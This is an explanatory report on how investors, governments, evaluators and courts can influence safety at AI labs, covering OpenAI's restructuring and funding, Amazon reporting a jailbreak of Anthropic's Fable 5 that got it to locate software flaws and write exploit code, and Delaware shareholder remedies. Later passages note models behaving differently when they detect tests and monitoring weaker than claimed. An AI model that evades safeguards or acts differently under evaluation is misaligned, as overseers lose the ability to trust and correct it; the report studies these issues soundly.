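Whether the Foundation gained or lost financially depends on how well OpenAI does. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, the 2023 terms gave the nonprofit 2% of profits until outside investors had received $261 billion. If everything beyond that went to the nonprofit, it would have received about $4 billion out of total profits of $200 billion, and $739 billion out of $1 trillion. With a 26% stake, it would get $52 billion and $260 billion respectively. The new terms are better for the Foundation below about $353 billion of profit and worse above that. This calculation leaves out the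 Foundation's right to extra shares, the yearly rise in Microsoft's cap and any later dilution, but it shows that investors got most of the gain if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable.

The investors did not get control. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025 even though the nonprofit still chose the board. It may have mostly wanted the profit cap removed, or it may have concluded that the attorneys general would not allow more.

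The safety terms came from those officials. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two, so an investor can argue that a long delay to a release cost too much. At OpenAI, that argument should fail if the board delayed the release for safety.

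The terms also protect the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require new safeguards or stop a release. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receive its papers. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes certain changes to its governance.

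The committee is not fully independent, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. OpenAI has not announced any case in which the committee stopped a release. The committee might have obtained changes in private, or had no objection to the models it saw.

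Musk's lawsuit did not undo any of this. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises.

### Conditional money and weaker demand in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money arrives, it will dilute earlier holders by about 14% and reduce the Foundation's stake to roughly 22%, but the Foundation's power over the board doesn't depend on how much it owns.

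Most of the money did not arrive at once. SaaStr estimated the split as follows.

| Investor | Paid at closing | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | $35 billion, if OpenAI meets a condition |
| SoftBank | $10 billion | $20 billion in two later payments |
| Nvidia | None in cash | $30 billion in computing credits |
| Others | $12 billion | None |
| Total | $37 billion | $85 billion |

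Amazon's $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described AGI in terms of "the majority of economically valuable human work", according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. It isn't public who would decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI under the deal. The condition rewards OpenAI for moving quickly to list its shares or build more capable models, much as Google's revenue targets reward speed at Anthropic. The reported terms include no matching safety test, though Amazon might have negotiated one privately.

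In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. Outside pressure had already increased. In May, ten state attorneys general asked the US securities regulator to scrutinise its documents before any listing, and a House committee had requested its policies on conflicts of interest, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026, and the target is now the first half of 2027.

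Private money became harder to find too. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. About $11 billion had come in by early December. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, though some of it may be non-cash.

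According to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), the same Financial Times report described investors as frustrated by OpenAI's opaque accounts. In September the company told them its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month earlier. Because the round is still unfilled, investors have a better chance of winning new rights than they had in 2024. Their reported complaints are about revenue, spending and the share price, not testing or security.

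## Amazon and Anthropic: an investor without a vote goes to the government

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a weakness in the safeguards of Anthropic's newest public model. About a day later the government restricted the model, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but its shares carried no vote on general matters, and it doesn't seem to have used any shareholder rights.

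Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for the general public, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. In that programme, selected organisations use such models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards against misuse for hacking.

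### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates. The account of the private calls comes from Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which both rely largely on unnamed sources. Times are in Washington local time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
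| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the weakness on a call with White House officials, then speaks to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Friday 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington without reaching agreement |
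| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

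The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order, and each had a reason to misremember how much notice the company got. According to Business Recorder, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials described a 24-hour effort to persuade the company to withdraw it voluntarily. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the directive arrived late on Friday afternoon, so a 24-hour effort would have had to begin almost as soon as Amazon gave its warning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was given no details of the threat in the 1 p.m. call. But Axios also quotes an official who said the government spent hours early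 on Friday urging Anthropic to act, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account.

### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. When they used it on Fable 5, the model identified a number of software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that made the underlying model unusual. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions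 that people need to ask when defending a computer system.

Officials were not persuaded. They had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The government has not published its technical reasoning, but the two sides may have been judging different risks. Anthropic measured what this jailbreak had produced, while officials may have worried more about what the next one could produce, since the model behind Fable's safeguards was unusually capable at hacking. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, even a harmless bypass is a warning about the safeguards. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, so for the company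 another one was weak evidence that the safeguards would fail badly.

Amazon's warning was one of several causes. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had angered officials by adding about 50 organisations to the government-approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Gizmodo suggested that the directive may already have been prepared. If so, Amazon's warning triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted to make.

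### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older, less capable model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined the safeguards from before and after the change and found both sets extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, government specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the government's order.

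Neither side has published a formal list of conditions for lifting the controls. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic announced several commitments alongside the new classifier:

- earlier government access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
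- quick notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- dedicated staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this was an extension of testing that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak Amazon reported would presumably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

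The classifier fixed one narrow problem but caused legitimate users some inconvenience. The promise of earlier testing could matter more, because it gives outsiders a chance to find weaknesses before a model is released to the public. It also goes well beyond anything in the model venture contract. But Anthropic made the promise in a public announcement and specified no penalty for breaking it.

### How Amazon knew, and why officials listened

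Besides being Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier, Amazon used its models, developed competing ones and was among the first 12 members of Glasswing.

Amazon's researchers seem to have found the weakness by using the product. Herrera and Nolan write that they stress-tested Fable after its release, when any customer could have done the same. No known account mentions a board paper, an investor briefing or a contractual right to information.

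If Amazon had read about the weakness in an investor report, telling the Treasury might have broken the confidentiality promise that investors usually make. That promise would not normally cover a finding from a product sold to the public, though Amazon's other contracts with Anthropic may have their own limits.

Amazon did not need to be an investor to give the warning, but it probably helped that it had staff who could test the model and that Jassy could speak to a cabinet member the same day. Amazon also hosts computing for governments, which gives officials a reason to trust its judgment on security. A venture fund with the same number of shares would probably have had none of these advantages. Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out, but he had led the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks might endanger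 banks.

Amazon also had weaker options. As a reseller, it could presumably have declined to offer Fable 5 to its own cloud customers until Anthropic fixed the problem, though there is no known report that it threatened to. People could still have used the model through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, and only the government could make Anthropic withdraw it everywhere.

### What Amazon may have wanted

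Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy raised the matter with officials, according to Herrera and Nolan. The notice must have been short, since Anthropic released the model only two days before Jassy's call. Security researchers often give a company weeks to fix a flaw before they publish it. But telling the government privately is less drastic than publishing, and the case for speed is stronger when a model already has very many users.

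Sources differ on how the conversation began. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was on a previously arranged call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take the matter to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to a request for feedback. Axios' sources said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. All three accounts could be partly true if Jassy mentioned the problem and officials then asked for more. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. The first two accounts make Amazon look less like an accuser, and both come from people close to the company.

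On a charitable reading, Amazon's staff found something that worried them, told Anthropic and then answered officials' questions honestly. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, which would have been an odd thing to stress if he wanted action against Anthropic alone.

Amazon also had a lot to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. If Amazon still owned about 14.6% of Anthropic in June, as it did at the November listing, its stake was worth roughly $141 billion at Anthropic's latest valuation. Every 1% fall in Anthropic's value would then have cost Amazon about $1.4 billion on paper, before counting any lost cloud business. Amazon's own models probably could not have gained enough from Fable's absence to make up for a large fall.

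On a more critical reading, Jassy showed the government, by speaking up, that Amazon would put officials' concerns ahead of loyalty to a company it partly owned. He almost certainly knew that the administration and Anthropic were already in conflict, as Herrera and Nolan note, and could have foreseen that officials might react strongly. Amazon had also agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so it depended less on Anthropic's success than before.

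The evidence fits a genuine warning better than an attempt to damage a competitor, but it doesn't settle whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government once the dispute became public. One of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked the company had "snitched".

### The earlier dispute over military use

Three months before Fable's release, some of Anthropic's investors had pushed for a settlement in a different dispute with the government. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's final demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

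Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using its models. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors were more worried about the company's other customers. Businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue, which was running at $19 billion a year, so the designation put part of roughly $15 billion in annual business revenue at risk.

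Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gives the best account of what investors did. Jassy discussed the dispute with Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and, according to a source, were also discussing possible solutions with other investors. Some investors approached people they knew in the administration. An industry association whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the proposed designation, without naming Anthropic.

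These investors used conversation and personal contacts. There is no known report that any of them threatened to withhold money, used a vote or invoked a contractual right. Reuters also does not report that Lightspeed, Iconiq or Jassy asked Anthropic to give up its two limits. Investors wanted the dispute resolved, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated. OpenAI said its own Pentagon deal, struck during the dispute, kept the same limits, so an investor could want an agreement without wanting weaker safeguards.

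Other investors took clearer positions on the limits. Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its position but argued that America's adversaries faced far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money, and Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital defended him in a newsletter. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors, so six interviews can't show which view was more common, and the largest holders said little in public.

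Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Investors' silence did not always mean they disapproved. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, and another feared making the conflict worse.

Anthropic kept both limits. The Next Web reported that emails a court released in the summer show Amodei holding to them throughout his exchanges with the Pentagon. The government imposed the designation, and a federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models.

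Anthropic was in a strong position to resist because investors had reportedly offered far more money in its February round than it sought. Some investors told Reuters that giving in would alienate employees and customers who admired Amodei's stance.

### Why the two episodes ended differently

In the Pentagon dispute, investors could only try to persuade Anthropic. In June, Amazon gave information to officials who could legally compel Anthropic to act. Founder control protects a lab's leaders from shareholder votes but not from government orders. Microsoft also influenced OpenAI in 2023 without relying on shareholder votes, but through jobs and computers it could supply itself.

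In both episodes, Jassy avoided opposing the administration. A wish to stay on good terms with it would explain both his reported silence with Hegseth and his warning to Bessent. Concern about safety could also explain the warning, and someone can worry about AI-assisted hacking without objecting to military uses of AI. It is unclear from the two episodes which motive mattered more.

An investor that goes to the government also can't control what officials do with its warning, and the officials' aims may have little to do with safety. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a public model over its safeguards. That same month, a presidential memo barred AI suppliers from disabling or modifying models that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves.

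## Safety terms, courts and outside checks after a round closes

Amazon could warn the government about Fable 5 because its own staff had found the weakness in a product on public sale. An investor that has no board seat and only suspects a problem needs evidence first. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so their shareholders can seek that evidence under Delaware law unless they have waived the right to do so.

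### The right to inspect company records

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any stockholder inspect a company's books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. It sets no minimum stake and doesn't require voting shares, so Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic should qualify. The stockholder sends a written demand under oath, describing the purpose and the records sought. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, if the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the inspection.

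Delaware courts had gradually widened stockholders' right to inspect company records to cover emails, texts and other informal documents, some of them many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). In March 2025 the state amended Section 220 to narrow that right. A court can now normally order a company to produce only the records on a fixed list, which includes minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received in connection with their decisions, and three years of annual accounts. A stockholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Later cases have still treated Section 220 as a viable way to obtain records, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025).

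For an investor worried about safety, a lot now depends on whether a decision reached the board. A test report is on the list if directors read it and then approved a release, but probably isn't if the chief executive approved the release alone. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, a law academic at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

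A safety concern alone is unlikely to count as a proper purpose. In *State ex rel. Pillsbury v. Honeywell* (1971), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to give company records to a man who had bought shares because he opposed Honeywell's production of bombs for the Vietnam War. But in 1987 a Delaware court gave a conservative group access to Chevron's shareholder list because the group wanted to warn other shareholders about the financial risks of doing business in Angola. An investor in a lab would therefore do better to base its request on lawsuits, lost customers and the value of its investment. If it wants to investigate wrongdoing, it also needs some evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred.

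The Delaware Court of Chancery case *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (2026) illustrates how slow and expensive it can be for a shareholder to obtain company records. Keesling, a former consultant with 5,000 shares in a small healthcare company, made four demands. He made the first two before he owned any shares and the third without an oath. He sent a valid demand on 26 November 2025, sued in February and won partial access on 14 August 2026, about eight and a half months after that demand. The company had told him that it expected to spend more than $300,000 if he sued over his allegations, and had offered him $200,000 for his shares. By comparison, Anthropic released, withdrew and restored Fable 5 in 22 days.

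### When a waiver holds

Many investors in private companies lack this right because they waive it under the model venture contract until the company goes public. According to a drafters' note in NVCA's form, the waiver will not work if it appears only in the charter or bylaws.

Keesling had signed a waiver too. The court found its wording clear but refused to enforce it, because he had no lawyer, did not negotiate the clause and wasn't experienced in this kind of investment. It contrasted him with the stockholders in an earlier case, *Manti Holdings*, who were sophisticated, had lawyers and bargaining power, and received something valuable in return. Venture funds and cloud companies look much more like the *Manti* stockholders. A lab employee who signed a standard option agreement could therefore be allowed to inspect board minutes that a fund with a billion-dollar stake could not.

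If Anthropic's earlier investors had signed the model terms, they regained the statutory right when the company listed in November 2026.

### Suing directors over safety

Stockholders' lawyers often inspect company records to gather evidence for lawsuits against directors, and the narrower list of records open to inspection may make those suits harder to bring, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records*. Two well-known cases about physical safety began this way.

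*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's claim go ahead because he had plausibly alleged that the board made no real effort to monitor food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about safety problems. The case settled for $60 million. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, which settled for $237.5 million. The money in such suits goes to the company, not to the stockholder who sued or to the victims.

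Directors are liable under this rule only if they acted in bad faith, for example by setting up no system of oversight or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. A lab whose safety committee meets regularly and keeps minutes would be hard to sue, even if the committee made a bad decision. In both cases, people had died and the company had lost a great deal of money before anyone sued. An investor who sued because they thought a lab tested its models too little would probably fail if they couldn't point to a loss.

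Investors in a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have a somewhat better argument. In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the Court of Chancery said that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on stockholder wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations "must balance" it against other interests (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). An Anthropic director could not defend a release that ignored a danger to the public by saying that it was profitable. But investors who sued would still have to meet the ownership threshold and overcome the courts' usual deference to directors.

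The 2025 amendments also made it harder to challenge deals in which a director or controlling stockholder has a personal interest, such as a lab buying services from its founder's other company. Such a deal can now gain protection if fully informed, disinterested directors approve it by a majority, or if disinterested stockholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*. Delaware's supreme court upheld that change in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Stockholders can still sue for breach of duty, but under different standards and with different remedies, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. Claims about neglected safety oversight don't usually involve such a deal, so this change should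 affect them less than the shorter list of records does.

### Suing over what the company said when it sold the shares

An investor can also sue a company that lied to sell its shares. In a private round, the claim may rest on written statements in the purchase agreement or on federal and state fraud law. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, the investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important to investors, and that the statement caused a loss. Buyers in a public listing can sue more easily because they need not prove intent to deceive.

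The hedge fund Partner Fund Management invested about $96 million in the blood-testing company Theranos in 2014. It sued in October 2016, accusing Theranos of lying about its technology, and settled the following May, more than three years after investing. The fund sued over its own money, though Theranos's faulty tests had also endangered patients.

An investor's claim that a lab misled them is stronger when the lab's statement was precise. If a lab tells investors that outside experts test every model before release, and they do not, an investor can try to prove the statement false. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague for that. Gadinis notes that Anthropic's founders wrote in the company's prospectus that it held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards. That statement is specific enough for a court to check.

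Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of warnings, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Anthropic discloses that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. These disclosures make it hard for a buyer to claim later that Anthropic hid the problems. But a company can still mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it knows that it already has.

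| Route | Cost to the investor | Delay | Would a safety concern alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect records | Legal fees that may exceed the value of a small stake | About 8.5 months in Keesling's case | No. The concern must bear on the investor's interest as a stockholder |
| Sue for breach of duty | High, though lawyers may work for a share of the recovery | About three years from the first Boeing crash to settlement | No. The investor must show bad faith or a similar failure, and usually harm to the company |
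| Sue over a false statement | High, especially if experts must estimate the loss | About seven months from suit to settlement at Theranos | No. The company must have misstated something that mattered to investors |

### Safety terms that investors could negotiate

An investor could avoid most of these difficulties by writing what it wants into the contract before closing. No AI lab is known to have published an investment contract that ties a financial investor's payments to safety tests, or that gives the investor regular safety reports, notice of serious incidents, or a veto over changes to a safety policy. Private side letters may contain such terms. The funding conditions that Rijo found in Anthropic's filed contracts are commercial.

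In the nearest known example, Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, shared a veto over model releases. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) describes a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain level of capability. Neither company has published the agreement behind the board. The arrangement did not work reliably. Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. This seems to be the test that OpenAI's directors later complained Altman had not disclosed to them.

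One donor, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, got further in 2017. It gave OpenAI $30 million, largely to gain a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that badly needed money, and Open Philanthropy was not trying to get into an oversubscribed round.

Each possible term has a weakness. Regular safety reports are easy to promise, but the lab writes them and can leave out whatever the contract does not name. An observer can ask questions, but the company can exclude observers to protect trade secrets, so the contract would have to limit that power for safety papers. Staged payments need a test that both sides will still accept a year later, when the models may be very different.

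A veto over weakening a safety policy would be the strongest term. It would also be the hardest to draft, because labs revise these policies often and one revision can tighten some parts and loosen others. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise stockholders by contract that it will seek their consent before certain decisions. Such agreements are among the records other stockholders can inspect, so a safety veto might not stay secret.

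### A serious-incident clause, worked through

Notice of serious incidents may be the most practical thing for investors to request, because the lab only has to describe what has already happened. The clause below is invented.

| Part of the clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider obtains a frontier model's weights; a model breaks into a system that the lab does not own; or the lab must report a serious incident to a regulator |
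| Notice | The lab tells the investors within 72 hours of learning of the incident |
| Verification | An evaluator chosen from a list agreed at closing reports within 30 days on the cause and on whether the fix works |
| Confidentiality | The evaluator sees the technical evidence, and the investors see only the conclusions |
| Breach | The investors may suspend their next payment until the lab gives notice and access |

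NVCA's model venture contract already lets an investor share confidential information with consultants who help it monitor its investment. In a sale or listing, the contract also requires the company to pay for one lawyer to act for all the investors, with a suggested limit of $150,000. NVCA's drafters say this encourages stockholders to coordinate their comments. Investors could similarly ask the lab to pay for one shared safety evaluator.

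Suppose investors agree to put $2 billion into a lab, paying $1.2 billion at closing and $800 million a year later at the same share price. Seven months after closing, someone steals a copy of the weights of the lab's best model. The lab tells nobody, and a newspaper reveals the theft two months later. The lab has clearly broken its promise to give notice within 72 hours.

The investors could sue for damages, but they would struggle to show that the late notice lost them money, particularly if the share price had risen. Suspending the $800 million payment looks like a stronger remedy, but its strength depends on the share price. If the price has doubled, the payment would buy shares worth $1.6 billion. By withholding it, the investors would give up an $800 million gain, and the lab could sell the same shares to someone else for twice as much. If the price has halved, the shares are worth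 only $400 million, so the investors would be glad not to pay and the lab would badly need the money. The threat is therefore weakest at successful labs, whose models are likely to matter most.

A better clause would let the investors suspend payment while keeping the agreed price. It could also let them appoint an observer after a breach, or entitle them to a court order requiring the lab to let the evaluator in. They might ask for extra shares as compensation, but Delaware courts won't enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss from it.

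### Asking alone and asking together

A lab with more offers than it needs can drop an investor that insists on this clause. How many investors would have to insist depends on how oversubscribed the round is. If investors offer *r* times the money the lab wants, the lab can fill the round without the group making the demand unless that group accounts for more than this share of the money on offer:

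1 − 1/*r*

If investors offer a lab twice the money it needs, a group would have to withhold more than half of the total to leave the round short. Anthropic reportedly attracted up to six times what it sought in February 2026, and at six times a group would have needed to withhold more than 83%. OpenAI's latest round was still unfilled in early December, so one large investor might be enough there.

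A group that big would be hard to hold together, since any member could get a larger allocation by leaving. The funds' own backers, such as pension funds and university endowments, could solve part of this problem. If enough of them made a serious-incident clause a condition of their money, a fund manager could truthfully tell a founder that the fund could not invest without one. If the manager broke that promise, the backers might not invest in its next fund.

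But this would affect only investors who manage other people's money in that way. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, about 90%, and Liang supplied about 40% of DeepSeek's first round himself. Pension funds also own shares in some of these big companies, but they have much less say over a single deal the company makes than over a venture fund's terms.

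Antitrust law limits what investors can agree on. Funds that bid for the same shares are competitors, so they may not fix the price they pay. Courts judge most other joint terms by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, although a pact to boycott any lab that refused the terms would be legally riskier. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of jointly using their stakes in coal companies to reduce coal output. The firms denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. A joint demand that labs delay their models would resemble the alleged conduct more closely than a joint demand for incident reports would, because a delay reduces what customers can buy.

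The safer course is for each investor to decide separately whether to adopt a published standard. NVCA could add an optional safety clause to its model contract, as it did for cybersecurity. An investor that asked for the clause would be requesting a standard term, so a founder would have less reason to take offence.

### What investors have promised in public

In November 2023 the US nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments on responsible AI, and more than 35 venture firms signed them. The commitments cover company-wide support for responsible AI, openness, forecasting risks and benefits, testing products for safety, and regular improvement.

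It is hard to tell whether the firms kept their pledge. It gave no one a contractual right to enforce, and no outside audit of the signatories is known. A firm could meet the pledge by recommending good practice to a startup, even if the startup did nothing. In the funding rounds examined here, nobody has reported that an investor cited the pledge or made safety testing a condition of investing. Private conversations could have had some effect, but the firms have published little that would show it.

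Votes at listed companies are easier to check. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. In 2024 it supported a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI. The proposal failed with about 37% of the vote. So at least one large investor acted on its stated view, though at a company where it had a vote and could buy shares without the founders' goodwill.

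### What evaluators and regulators can see and compel

Gadinis argues that Anthropic's greatest weakness is monitoring, because companies that discover a failure often hide it. In corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did. Anthropic has let in some outsiders, and according to Mowshowitz, it will accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work within the company) even if its rivals do not.

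METR has already seen far more of Anthropic's safety work than an investor would see under the model contract. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of misaligned models, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

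Investors can read these conclusions without negotiating for anything, but they cannot see all the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative for the November estimate, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation and cannot make the company change a safeguard, although it can publish a harsh judgment.

The European Commission can compel AI developers to make changes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, and developers of the most capable models must report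 serious incidents to it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Major Investor under the model contract | Accounts, budget and answers from officers, but not trade secrets | Delivery of the agreed information |
| Stockholder using Section 220 | Listed records related to a proper purpose | Production of those records, through a court |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data that Anthropic agrees to share | Nothing |
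| European Commission | Company documents and the model itself | Corrective measures, limits on EU sales, and fines |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety procedures and models before release | New safeguards or a halt to a release |

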